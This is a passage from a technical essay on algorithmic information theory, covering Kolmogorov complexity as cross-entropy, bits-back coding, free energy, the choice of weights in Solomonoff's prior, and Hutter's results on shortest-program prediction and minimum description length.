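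These definitions require probabilities that sum to 1, but the values of m sum to less than 1. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, assign the missing probability to an extra "undefined" outcome. This leaves m(f) unchanged, so the identity holds exactly.

Alternatively, we can divide every probability by the total. Baez and Stay (2010), in *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, do this for programs that print a whole number n. Their total is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program halts, and the divergence becomes

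−log₂ m(n) + log₂ Ω.

(Their printed definition of relative entropy has a stray minus sign, but this result agrees with the usual definition.) If Ω were 1/4, for example, the correction would make every number 2 bits simpler. No algorithm can compute the correction exactly, but it doesn't affect comparisons between numbers.

### Is it just a logarithm?

In one sense, the identity is trivial, because the same calculation works for any outcome of any distribution. A fair die lands on six with probability 1/6, so the cross-entropy of a distribution that is certain of a six, relative to the die's distribution, is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Information theorists call this the surprisal of the outcome.

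We can also write K as a cross-entropy. If we give each function f the weight of its shortest program alone, 2^(−K(f)), the weights sum to at most 1, and the cross-entropy of δ relative to them is exactly K(f). So we can't use the identity to decide whether to count all the programs or only the shortest. To decide that, we need a reason to prefer one distribution over the other, such as Soares's argument about arbitrary choices.

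The identity is more useful for showing what kind of quantity −log₂ m is. Many authors call it "algorithmic entropy", although a single known object has no entropy in Shannon's sense. It measures how badly a distribution over random programs predicts the object. Soares describes it as the surprise of Solomonoff induction if f were true. Baez and Stay therefore describe algorithmic entropy as a special case of the entropy used in statistical physics, whereas others had seen an analogy. On their account, K is, up to a constant, the information we gain by learning a number when we previously knew only that a random program had printed it.

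Writing the measure this way also shows how to extend it from a known object to an uncertain one.

### When the source is uncertain

Let P be any computable distribution over finite strings. The expected value of −log₂ m(x), when x comes from P, is the cross-entropy

H(P, m) = H(P) + D(P‖m).

The expected value of K obeys a similar rule. Gács gives the theorem as

H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + c,

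where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities P(x).

The lower bound follows from Shannon's theorem, because the shortest programs for different strings form a prefix-free code. For the upper bound, *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* builds a program for x from three parts: the shortest program for P, which takes K(P) bits; a fixed-length routine that constructs an efficient code for P; and the codeword for x, which takes about −log₂ P(x) bits. Averaging the total length over P gives the bound. Since −log₂ m never exceeds K, the expected value of −log₂ m has the same upper bound, so the divergence D(P‖m) is at most K(P) + c.

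For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the entropy is 1,000 bits. If a 50-bit program computes the probabilities, the expected K is between 1,000 and 1,050 + c bits. For complicated sources, the expected K can exceed the entropy by much more. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, however complex the messages are. If it chooses between two unrelated, patternless strings of a million bits each, the expected K is about a million bits. This is consistent with the theorem because a program for P has to contain both strings, so K(P) is about two million bits.

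For finite strings it hardly matters which measure we average, because Levin's coding theorem keeps the two expected values within a constant of each other. For functions, −log₂ m is easier to bound. Suppose a random procedure S outputs a program and halts, and let P(f) be the probability that this program computes f. A machine can read a description of S, use coin flips to run it, and then run the program it produces. This gives

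−log₂ m(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(S) + c,

and nobody has to recognise which of the resulting programs compute the same function. If the same bound held for K(f), the gap for total functions would be constant, which remains unproven.

### What redundancy is worth

Divergence also gives a formula for how many bits we save by having several programs to choose from. Suppose f has programs of lengths l₁, l₂ and so on, and we choose among them at random, taking program i with probability qᵢ. Then

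−log₂ Σ 2^(−lᵢ) = min over q of (Σ qᵢlᵢ − H(q)).

The negative log-probability is therefore the lowest possible value of the expected length minus the entropy of the choice.

To prove this, let W be the total weight Σ 2^(−lᵢ), and let bᵢ = 2^(−lᵢ)/W be program i's share of it. Taking logarithms gives lᵢ = −log₂ bᵢ − log₂ W. The expected length under q is then H(q, b) − log₂ W, and subtracting H(q) leaves

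Σ qᵢlᵢ − H(q) = −log₂ W + D(q‖b).

The divergence is never negative and vanishes when q equals b. The best choice therefore picks each program in proportion to its weight.

With two 17-bit programs, the expected length is 17 bits however we choose between them, and an even choice has 1 bit of entropy, so the result is 17 − 1 = 16 bits. With three 5-bit programs, the result is 5 − log₂ 3, or about 3.42 bits. Soares's definition gives the same values directly.

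When the lengths differ, we have to trade length against entropy. Take one program of 4 bits and two of 5 bits, with a total weight of 1/16 + 2/32 = 1/8:

| How we choose | Expected length | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the 4-bit program | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| each program equally often | 4.67 | 1.58 | 3.08 |
| 1/2 for the 4-bit program, 1/4 for each of the others | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

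Always choosing the shortest program gives K, because a fixed choice has no entropy. K exceeds the negative log-probability by D(q‖b), which here equals −log₂ of the shortest program's share of the total weight. In this example, the 4-bit program has half the weight, so the difference is 1 bit.

A function on a universal machine has infinitely many programs, so the expected length and the entropy may both be infinite. If they are, we can still bring the difference as close to −log₂ W as we like by choosing among only finitely many programs.

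### Bits-back coding

Entropy is subtracted from length because the choice between programs can carry part of another message. A sender who can use either of two 17-bit programs still sends 17 bits, but one bit of another message can determine which program to send. This is the idea behind bits-back coding. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace it to Wallace in 1990, followed by Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*.

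Suppose Alice wants to tell Bob "yes", and their code has three codewords for it: 0110, 10010 and 11101. Alice also has an unrelated compressed file to send. They have agreed that she will use the next bits of the file to choose the codeword:

| Next bits of the file | Codeword sent | Bits sent | Bits of the file recovered | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0110 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10010 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
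| 11 | 11101 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If the file continues with 10, Alice sends 10010. Bob decodes this as "yes". He then lists all the codewords for "yes" and uses the agreed rule to work out from Alice's choice that the next bits of the file are 10. He adds them to his copy of the file, so Alice doesn't have to send them separately. The message therefore adds only 3 bits to the total she sends, although the shortest codeword for "yes" has 4.

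Alice and Bob must share the full list of codewords for each message and the rule for choosing among them. If the rule's probabilities q differ from the ideal shares b, Alice and Bob lose D(q‖b) bits on average.

Alice also needs other data to send. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes that without it, a random choice is worse than the best fixed one. The survey describes a solution called chaining, in which the compressed form of earlier messages serves as the other data. Bob decodes the last message first and recovers bits that belong to the messages before it. Only the start of the chain needs extra data.

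Hinton and van Camp wanted to measure the information in a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The sender and receiver both know the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender trains a network and gets a probability distribution Q for each weight instead of an exact value. The sender then uses random bits to pick an exact value from Q, and transmits it using a code based on a distribution P agreed in advance, along with the network's errors. From these, the receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, repeats the training to get Q, and works out which random bits the sender used.

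Suppose P and Q are bell curves with the same centre, and standard deviations of 1 for P and 1/4 for Q. The sender needs 21.37 bits on average to specify the weight to 20 binary places, but the receiver recovers 20.05 of them. The net length is D(Q‖P), about 1.32 bits. Ten more binary places would add 10 bits to both figures and leave the net length unchanged, so the choice of precision is arbitrary.

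The savings can be large. Frey and Hinton (1996), in *Free energy coding*, doubled the compression on a simple test problem. In *Efficient stochastic source coding and an application to a Bayesian network source model*, they used a code with 2^60 possible codewords for each input symbol, and bits-back coding needed little more than half as many bits as sending the shortest codeword. Levin's theorem doesn't rule out this gap, because it applies to universal machines. An ordinary code can't run a decoder that replaces a whole class of long codewords with one short one.

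The method is still in use. *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) mentions shuffle coding, a leading method for compressing data whose order doesn't matter. In the earlier example of 10 identical particles, the order of the list could store nearly 22 bits of other data.

### Length as energy

Hinton and van Camp noticed that expected length minus entropy has the same form as free energy in statistical physics. A physical system has many possible states, each with its own energy. At temperature T, in suitable units, its free energy is

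F = expected energy − T × entropy.

The system settles into the Boltzmann distribution, which minimises F and makes low-energy states more probable. If we treat each program for f as a state and its length as that state's energy, K is the lowest energy. At a temperature of 1, with entropy in bits, the Boltzmann distribution gives each program its share bᵢ of the total weight, and F is the negative log-probability.

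Other temperatures give measures between these two. The general formula is

F = −T log₂ Σ 2^(−lᵢ/T),

which approaches K as T falls to zero. In Soares's example of one 4-bit program against three 5-bit programs, the single program has F = 4 at every temperature, while the group of three has F = 5 − 1.58T. The group is simpler at T = 1, but below about 0.63 the single program is. Ice and water compete in a similar way. Ice has the lower energy, but water has many more states and wins once the temperature is high enough.

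However, we can't raise the temperature above 1, because the sum of 2^(−l/T) over all halting programs is infinite for any T above 1, a result Baez and Stay cite from Kohtaro Tadaki. The sum over only the programs that print a single string x is also infinite, because a fixed header can turn any halting program into one that discards its output and prints x.

Levin's theorem has no counterpart in ordinary physics either, because a physical system doesn't have a low-energy state merely because it has many high-energy ones. For example, 1,000 magnets that can each point up or down without any change in energy have 2^1000 states of lowest energy, so at T = 1 the free energy is 1,000 bits below the lowest energy. This difference grows without limit as magnets are added, whereas for finite strings it never exceeds the constant c.

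Treating length as energy is also a matter of convenience. Baez and Stay use the logarithm of a program's running time as its energy, its length as its volume, and its output as the number of molecules. They derive equations like those for a gas and describe a heat engine that runs on programs. But they say that they chose the analogies "somewhat arbitrarily" and that their significance is unclear. In their scheme, the weights 2^(−l) correspond to an infinite temperature, at which running time has no effect.

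Other researchers apply complexity to the states of physical systems. Baez and Stay contrast their approach with that of Li and Vitányi, who add the complexity of a state's description to its entropy, so program length contributes to entropy instead of energy. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) defines a free energy for each individual state, whereas the free energy that matches −log₂ m belongs to a whole collection of programs.

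## Which of the two does Solomonoff's prior use?

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits observed so far. If the observed bits are x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where M is Solomonoff's distribution. M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, so the predictions depend on all of these programs, not only the shortest.

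"Solomonoff's prior" also refers to a set of weights that gives the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. M is a weighted average of hypotheses, but more than one set of weights produces it. Some sets depend on every code for a hypothesis, and others only on the length of a shortest description.

### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis ν gives each string x a probability ν(x) that the sequence begins with x. It can be deterministic, such as "the sequence is the binary digits of π", or random, such as "each bit is a 1 with probability 2/3". The hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so a hypothesis may leave some chance that the sequence stops. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the class is this large because an algorithm can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, but no algorithm can list all the computable probability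 distributions and nothing else.

Each of these hypotheses describes the output of some monotone machine fed with coin flips. The universal machine U first reads a self-delimiting header hᵢ, which names a machine Tᵢ, and then runs Tᵢ on the rest of its input. The rest is still random, so the output follows the hypothesis νᵢ that belongs to Tᵢ. Therefore

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|hᵢ|) νᵢ(x), summed over all i.

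Feeding random bits to U is equivalent to drawing a hypothesis at random and letting it generate the sequence.

Just as a function has many programs, every hypothesis appears infinitely often in the standard list, as *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) notes. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang collects these repetitions and gives each hypothesis the total weight of its headers:

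w(ν) = Σ 2^(−|hᵢ|), summed over all i with νᵢ = ν.

Lang calls w the "a priori prior" because it follows from the definition of M without any further choice. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) also assigns program strings weights of 2^(−length) and derives its prior over hypotheses from those weights.

The more common prior gives position i on the list the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number i on a separate prefix-free machine. This produces the mixture

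ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(i)) νᵢ(x), summed over all i.

The two priors can rank hypotheses differently. Suppose hypothesis A has one 10-bit header and B has eight 12-bit headers. B's total weight is 8 × 2^(−12) = 2^(−9), twice A's. If K(i) happened to equal each header's length, B's simplest position would have only a quarter of the weight of A's.

### Why the predictions are nearly the same

M and ξ are both lower semicomputable semimeasures, so each mixture includes the other as a hypothesis. If M is at position j on the list, then ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(j)) M(x). If ξ belongs to the machine with header hₖ, then M(x) is at least 2^(−|hₖ|) ξ(x). For example, if K(j) = 20 and |hₖ| = 30, then M(x) is at most 2^20 times ξ(x), and ξ(x) is at most 2^30 times M(x), however long x is.

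Lang points out that this proof hardly uses K. Any positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below would give the same result, provided they sum to at most 1.

The two mixtures can predict individual bits differently even though their probabilities for whole strings differ by at most a constant factor. If a computable distribution generates the sequence, both mixtures converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. But according to Sterkenburg, for any two predictors of this type, there are sequences on which they don't converge to the same predictions.

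### Three machines, one mixture

Even when two priors give exactly the same predictions, they can disagree about the hypotheses. Lang shows this with three machines, T, T₀ and T₁. T reads one bit and then behaves like T₀ if the bit is 0, or like T₁ if it is 1. Its hypothesis is therefore ν = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁. If all three hypotheses have weight 1/3, the mixture is

⅓ν + ⅓ν₀ + ⅓ν₁ = ½ν₀ + ½ν₁,

which is also the mixture that gives ν₀ and ν₁ half the weight each and ν none.

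To see what happens when data arrive, suppose T₀ prints only zeros and T₁ only ones. The table shows the weights of ν, ν₀ and ν₁ before and after observing a 0:

| Prior weights of ν, ν₀, ν₁ | Weights after a 0 | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

In the comments under his post, Lang first said that the last prior differs in practice because its weights can never change. He withdrew this when a reader questioned it, since ν itself shifts its predictions from ν₁ to ν₀ when a 0 appears. A commenter also mentioned theoretical agent designs that use the weights of hypotheses directly, for instance to seek knowledge. The form of the prior could matter for these agents, although the commenter thought this was arguably a defect in the designs.

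The same ambiguity exists in M. U is a monotone machine, so M is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture. If we set its weight w(M) to zero and divide the other weights by 1 − w(M), the mixture is still exactly M.

### The error bound

The weight of the true hypothesis limits how badly a mixture can predict. Suppose the true sequence is deterministic, and the hypothesis that predicts it has weight w. Then M(x) is at least w for every beginning x of the sequence. M(x) is the product of the probabilities that M gave to the successive bits of x, so the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities add up to −log₂ M(x), which is at most −log₂ w.

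If w is 2^(−100), the total never exceeds 100 bits. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the total grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times, even in an infinite sequence.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a bound for random sources as well. Let μ be the distribution that generates the sequence, and write M(1|x) for M(x1)/M(x), and likewise for μ. Hutter measures the error after x by

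(√M(0|x) − √μ(0|x))² + (√M(1|x) − √μ(1|x))².

This error is at most the divergence of M's prediction from μ's, measured in natural logarithms. The expected divergences for successive bits add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) for the whole string. Since M(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x), the ratio is never more than 1/w(μ). It follows that

total expected error ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Lang notes that this bound is a cross-entropy, that of the distribution certain of μ relative to the prior weights.

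For a weight of 2^(−100), the bound is about 69.3. If the source is a fair coin, a prediction of 90 percent for heads has an error of about 0.21, so the expected number of predictions with at least that much error is at most 328.

A similar guarantee holds even if no hypothesis on the list is true. Sterkenburg shows that, on any string, the mixture's total negative log-probability exceeds that of any hypothesis ν on the list by at most −log₂ w(ν). This again follows because M(x) is at least w(ν)ν(x).

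### Which weights give the better bound?

M's prediction errors are the same however we divide it into hypotheses, so the choice of weights affects only the bound we can prove. Total-code weights give the bound ln(1/w(μ)). Index weights give the bound K(i) ln 2 for the mixture ξ, where i is any index of μ, and switching from ξ to M adds a constant to this bound. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the corresponding inequality, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(x), without the constant.

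The index weights 2^(−K(i)) give the best bound, up to a constant, of any weights on positions that an algorithm can approximate from below. This follows from Levin's coding theorem, which implies, as Bédard notes, that 2^(−K(i)) is at least a constant times any such weighting. For example, the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) sum to 1 but give position 2^1000 only about 2^(−2000). The number 2^1000 is easy to describe, with K at most about 17 bits plus a constant, so its index weight is at least about 2^(−17) times a constant.

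Total-code weights are probably outside this class, because no general method can recognise which machines implement the hypothesis ν. So w could give a better bound for some hypotheses without contradicting the optimality result.

The headers form a prefix-free code that an algorithm can decode, so K(i) is at most |hᵢ| + c for some constant c. Each position's index weight is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the weight of its header, and the index weights of all positions of ν add up to at least 2^(−c) w(ν). So w can give a much better bound only if we count just the index weight of ν's simplest position.

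A similar question to the one about functions is whether the simplest position can have much less weight than all positions together. A commenter on Lang's post suggested that Gács's proof for sequences could be adapted to functions and semimeasures, but had not checked this carefully.

Approximating the weights is also of limited use for prediction. The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise as the approximation improves, but the prediction is their ratio, M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approximate the predictions from below for either mixture.

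### A machine that reads every header twice

Index weights change by at most a constant factor when we replace the prefix-free machine that defines K, but total-code weights can change much more when we replace U. Lang credits the argument to Cole Wyeth.

Build a machine V that works like U but requires each header to appear twice:

V(hhp) = U(hp),

with no output for any other input. V is still universal, because it has a header for every monotone machine. But a header that had weight 2^(−|h|) on U now has weight 2^(−2|h|), the square of the old one. The sum of the squares of positive numbers is at most the square of their sum, so a hypothesis with total weight w on U has at most w² on V. A weight of 2^(−10) falls to 2^(−20) or less, and a weight of 2^(−1000) to 2^(−2000) or less. No constant factor covers both.

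The change can reverse a ranking. With the headers given earlier for A and B, B had twice A's weight on U. On V, A has 2^(−20) and B has 8 × 2^(−24) = 2^(−21), so A has twice B's weight.

Meanwhile, the distribution over sequences changes by no more than a constant factor. Suppose U's header has 30 bits. V can simulate U after 60 bits, so V's distribution is at least 2^(−60) times U's. For a hypothesis ν with weight 2^(−1000) on U, this limits V's excess log loss to 1,060 bits, whereas ν's weight on V gives a limit of at least 2,000 bits. The better bound comes from programs that first make V simulate U, and V's total-code prior counts these programs toward the hypothesis M instead of ν.

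Lang concludes that index weights are probably the better basis for further theory, but he finds total-code weights more natural. Total-code weights need no second machine, and they make the mixture formula an exact identity, whereas index weights reproduce M only up to a constant factor. He considers the choice of index weights arbitrary, since many other weights would also work.

### Which universal priors are equivalent?

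Textbooks often treat Solomonoff's distribution and mixtures of all hypotheses as interchangeable. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, compare three definitions:

- **Solomonoff priors** are the output distributions of universal monotone machines with random input.
- **Universal mixtures** average all lower semicomputable semimeasures, using positive weights that an algorithm can approximate from below.
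- **Universally dominant semimeasures** are lower semicomputable and at least a constant times every other lower semicomputable semimeasure, where the constant may depend on the other one.

Researchers already knew that Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that the two classes are identical, apart from the value for the empty string. Every Solomonoff prior is a mixture because U's programs begin with headers. Conversely, they build a machine for any given mixture by splitting each weight into powers of 1/2. A weight of 5/16 is 1/4 + 1/16, so its hypothesis gets a 2-bit header and a 4-bit header. The Kraft–Chaitin inequality guarantees that the algorithm can assign all the headers, even though it computes the weights only gradually.

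This result applies to index weights. Some universal machine has exactly ξ as its Solomonoff distribution, and on that machine the total-code weight of ν is the sum of 2^(−K(i)) over all positions i of ν. Changing the machine that defines K changes this sum by at most a constant factor. The instability in Wyeth's example therefore comes from wasteful headers, not from counting every code.

The class of universally dominant semimeasures is strictly larger than the class of universal mixtures. Under a universal mixture, if the output begins with x, the chance that it stops there is at least a positive constant times 2^(−K(|x|)), because a program can run another program until it has printed |x| bits and then stop. Suppose we take any dominant semimeasure, halve its probabilities for all strings of two or more bits, and set the probabilities of 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. The result is still dominant,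 but it cannot be a universal mixture because the first bit is certain to be printed. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still relies on the definitions of Wood and colleagues.

The input doesn't have to come from a fair coin either. Sterkenburg (2017) proves that any computable distribution that is continuous, meaning it gives each infinite sequence probability zero, leads to the same class of priors on suitable universal machines. With a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time, a program's weight depends on more than its length. In his later paper, Sterkenburg argues that the guarantee of eventual success comes from dominance, and that it's unclear what a preference for short programs adds. This is a fair objection if we care only about convergence. The weights still determine how large an error the bound allows before convergence, although another universal machine could give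 a favoured hypothesis a much larger weight.

### One code for each hypothesis

Wyeth suggested to Lang that the two priors might agree if each hypothesis appeared on the list only once. This would require a Friedberg numbering of semimeasures. A machine built on that numbering, like the one described for functions, would give a semimeasure ν a total weight within a constant factor of 2^(−K(i)), where i is ν's only position on the list.

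A commenter on Lang's post says it is an unverified guess that such a list exists for semimeasures. Hutter once suggested that one might exist, but the commenter doubted that Hutter believed it. Lists without repetition exist for related collections. *Arithmetic complexity via effective names for random sequences* (2010) reports that Friedberg found one in 1958 for the sets whose members an algorithm can list. *Numberings and randomness* (2014) gives one for the real numbers that an algorithm can approximate from below.

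The 2014 paper uses a criterion due to Kummer, which seems to cover semimeasures too. It requires that one algorithm can list a set of special hypotheses without repetition and another can list all the rest. If a finite set of lower bounds, such as "ν(01) exceeds 1/8", all hold for one of the rest, they must also all hold for each of infinitely many special hypotheses.

We can choose hypotheses ρ₁, ρ₂, …, each with finitely many non-zero values, all rational, and with ρₙ(0) + ρₙ(1) = 1 − 2^(−n). To list a different hypothesis, an algorithm can fix in advance a range for this total that contains the total of only one ρₙ, along with a string to which the hypothesis and that ρₙ will give different probabilities. If the hypothesis has a total of 1, the algorithm can instead approach it in steps that never stop at any ρₙ. This sketch suggests that the list exists but does not fully prove it. Even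 if the list exists, the gap on ordinary machines remains unknown, as it does for functions.

### Does induction settle on the heaviest hypothesis?

Soares says that Solomonoff induction concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest negative log-probability among those that fit the data, and not on the one with the lowest K. After observing x, the weight of a hypothesis is

w(ν)ν(x)/M(x).

If several deterministic hypotheses fit the data, ν(x) is 1 for each, so their total-code weights still determine their order. In this sense Soares is right, practically by definition, as he says. A different set of weights for the same M could change the order.

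His example of one 4-bit code against three 5-bit codes doesn't quite establish the claim. The three codes agree on the next bit, but they may disagree later and so belong to three different hypotheses. In that case the 4-bit hypothesis has the highest weight, 2/5, against 1/5 for each of the others. The next bit is still more likely to be 1, because the three hypotheses that predict it have a combined weight of 3/5.

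If all the hypotheses are deterministic and never stop, and one of them is true, its share of the weight approaches 1 as the data refute the others, even if it started with very little. With semimeasures as hypotheses, the weight never concentrates on a single one that makes definite predictions. Putting ν = M in the formula gives w(M)M(x)/M(x) = w(M), so the hypothesis M keeps its original share whatever the data are.

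## Does predicting from the shortest program alone work as well?

Solomonoff's distribution M predicts the next bit by averaging over every program that fits the data. A simpler predictor keeps only the shortest program for each continuation. It replaces M(x1)/M(x) with

2^(−Km(x1)) / 2^(−Km(x)) = 2^(Km(x) − Km(x1)),

where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. If Km is 50 for x and 53 for x1, the predictor gives a 1 the value 1/8.

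Hutter studied the shortest-program predictor because, of the usual complexity measures, Km is the closest to KM, the negative logarithm of M. This predictor generally does worse than M. If a program generates the sequence, both eventually predict it correctly, but the shortest-program predictor may take exponentially longer. If the source is random, its predictions may never become correct.

### Close values, different predictions

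Two complexity measures that are close in value may not predict equally well, because a prediction is a ratio of two values, and a small change in either can alter the ratio a great deal. Hutter observed in 2003 that researchers had taken the closeness of two such measures as a sign that they predict about equally well.

Suppose KM(x) is 1,000 bits and M gives the next bit a 90 percent chance of being 0. Another measure agrees with M on x1 but is 4 bits, or about 0.4 percent, higher on x0, so it gives x0 only 1/16 of the weight that M does. The weights of 0 and 1 are then in the ratio 0.9/16 to 0.1, so the chance of a 0 falls to 36 percent and 1 becomes the more likely next bit.

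Prefix-free K is a more extreme case. It exceeds KM by at most a logarithmic amount, yet Hutter shows that it can fail completely as a predictor. Take any universal machine U′ for halting programs and build a new one, U, with

U(00p) = U′(p)0 and U(1p) = U′(p)1.

U's shortest program for x followed by 0 is two bits longer than U′'s shortest program for x, while its shortest program for x followed by 1 is only one bit longer. So K(x0) = K(x1) + 1 for every x, and the predictor always predicts 1, even after a million zeros. Counting all the halting programs doesn't help, because their total weight for x1 is also exactly twice that for x0. The predictor fails because K measures how hard it is to print a string and stop, which gives little information about how the string would continue.

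For measures that stay within a fixed factor of M on all strings, Hutter proves a partial guarantee. If b(x) always lies between aM(x) and cM(x), the values that b gives to the wrong next bits along a sequence x add up to at most

(c/a) × ln 2 × KM(x).

For a computable sequence whose KM never exceeds 20 bits, the bound is about 14 for M and about 222 for a measure that can be up to 16 times smaller than M. The guarantee is of little use for random sources because their KM(x) grows without limit.

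### What the shortest program keeps and loses

The following table summarises Hutter's results.

| Property | M | 2^(−Km) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a constant times every computable distribution | yes | yes |
| At least a constant times every lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes | no |
| Never rises as the string gets longer | yes | yes |
| An algorithm can approximate it from below | yes | yes |
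| Values of x0 and x1 add up to at most the value of x | yes | no |
| Predictions converge for every computable sequence | yes | yes, perhaps slowly |
| Predictions converge for every computable random source | yes, with probability 1 | no |

The fifth property, which makes M a semimeasure, matters most here. Suppose a program prints zeros forever and is the shortest program for every long string of zeros. If x is one of these strings, adding another 0 leaves Km unchanged, so 2^(−Km) is the same for x0 as for x. It is also positive for x1, so the values for x0 and x1 add up to more than the value for x. The same happens along every computable sequence at all but finitely many steps. Solomonoff's convergence proof requires a semimeasure, so it doesn't apply to 2^(−Km).

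The shortest-program predictor does very well on the bits that actually occur. Km is a whole number that never falls as the string grows, so if the shortest program for the whole sequence has 20 bits, Km can rise at most 20 times. At every other step, the predictor gives the correct bit the value 1. M never gives the correct bit the full value 1, because some of its weight always remains on programs that predict something else.

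But the predictor may also give the wrong bit the value 1. Hutter builds a machine on which this continues for a very long time. The machine first reads s bits. If they are all 0, it prints zeros forever. If they are all 1, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine on the rest of its input. Each of the remaining 2^s − 2 strings makes it print zeros before some step t and a 1 at step t, with a different t for each string.

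Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. At each of the first 2^s − 2 steps, the shortest program that continues with a 0 and the shortest that continues with a 1 both have s bits, so program length doesn't determine which to predict. For s = 64, this lasts for about 18 billion billion steps.

M does not have this problem. At step t, one s-bit program predicts a 1, and the other surviving ones predict a 0. Ignoring the universal part of the machine, the probability of a 1 is 1/(2^s − t). For s = 64, these probabilities add up to about 44 over the whole period, whereas the shortest-program predictor gives the wrong bit a total value of 2^64 − 2.

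The machine is contrived, but with a 64-bit header it can run any program written for an ordinary one. Hutter also proves that the total value of the wrong bits is at most a constant times the cube of Km. The constant depends on the machine and can be exponentially large, as it is here. He leaves open whether any universal machine has a constant of reasonable size.

### When the source is random

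Because Km is a whole number, the predictor can give a bit only the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If a biased coin produces a 1 with probability 3/8, every prediction is off by at least 1/8. Rescaling the two values to add up to 1 allows a few more probabilities, such as 1/3 and 2/3, but a coin with probability 5/12 falls halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, so every prediction is still off by at least 1/12.

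Another of Hutter's examples shows a problem that, unlike this one, can't be dismissed as rounding. A machine reads a 1 and then copies the rest of its input to its output, except that it holds back any run of ones until the next 0 arrives. The shortest input that produces x0 consists of the initial 1, the bits of x and a 0. The shortest input that produces x1 is one bit longer, because the new 1 appears only after another 0. The shortest-program predictor therefore assigns a 0 twice the probability of a 1.

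If the input comes from a fair coin, 0 and 1 are equally likely. M gives them equal probability because it also includes the longer programs for x1, which end in 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Their weights relative to the program for x0 are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

This mistake can substantially increase the predictor's loss. Suppose that wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 and wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 2/3. With a fair coin, always predicting 1 gives an average loss of 1/3 per step, while always predicting 0 gives 1/2. The shortest-program predictor always chooses 0, so its average loss is 50 percent higher than necessary. Hutter then adds a universal machine behind a long header, and the result still holds with high probability.

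He also gives a version that works in 10-bit blocks. Of the 1,024 possible input blocks, 1,023 produce output that starts with a 1, and one produces output that starts with a 0. The machine withholds all output until that last block appears. At the start of a block, the true probability of a 1 is 1,023/1,024. But a program for x1 needs 10 extra bits to release the output, so the shortest-program predictor favours 0 by 1,024 to 1. This error is too large to come from rounding to whole bits.

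Levin proved that 2^(−Km) stays within a constant factor of M along almost every sequence from a computable source. Hutter points out that a constant factor can change which continuation ranks highest, so a bound like this doesn't imply that choosing the continuation with the highest 2^(−Km) is eventually as good as choosing the most probable one. Vitányi and Li had drawn that conclusion from a similar result.

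### Minimum description length

The predictor does better if the single thing it keeps is a probabilistic hypothesis. Minimum description length, or MDL, selects the hypothesis ν that minimises

−log₂ w(ν) − log₂ ν(x).

The first term is the length of the hypothesis ν, which has weight w(ν), and the second is the length of the data x in the optimal code for ν. Statisticians call this two-part MDL. Prediction with 2^(−Km) is the one-part version, in which a single program produces the data.

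For example, suppose it takes 2 bits to say that a coin is fair and 10 bits to say that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. After 10 tosses with 7 heads, the total lengths are 12 bits for the fair coin and about 18.8 for the biased one, so MDL selects the fair coin. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the total lengths are 102 bits and about 98.1 bits, so MDL selects the biased one.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two ways to predict with MDL. The static method selects the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its prediction. The dynamic method appends each possible next bit to the data and compares the lengths of the resulting shortest total descriptions. Both methods' predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, even for random sources, as long as the true distribution is one of the hypotheses. Under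 that condition, two-part MDL avoids the permanent failures of 2^(−Km).

### The price of keeping one hypothesis

Poland and Hutter measure the error at each step by squaring the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible bit, and adding the results. They then bound the expected total over an infinite sequence. Let w be the weight of the true distribution, so that −log₂ w is its complexity in bits:

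| Predictor | Bound on total error | For a 20-bit truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all hypotheses | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled to sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | about 1.05 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | about 22 million |

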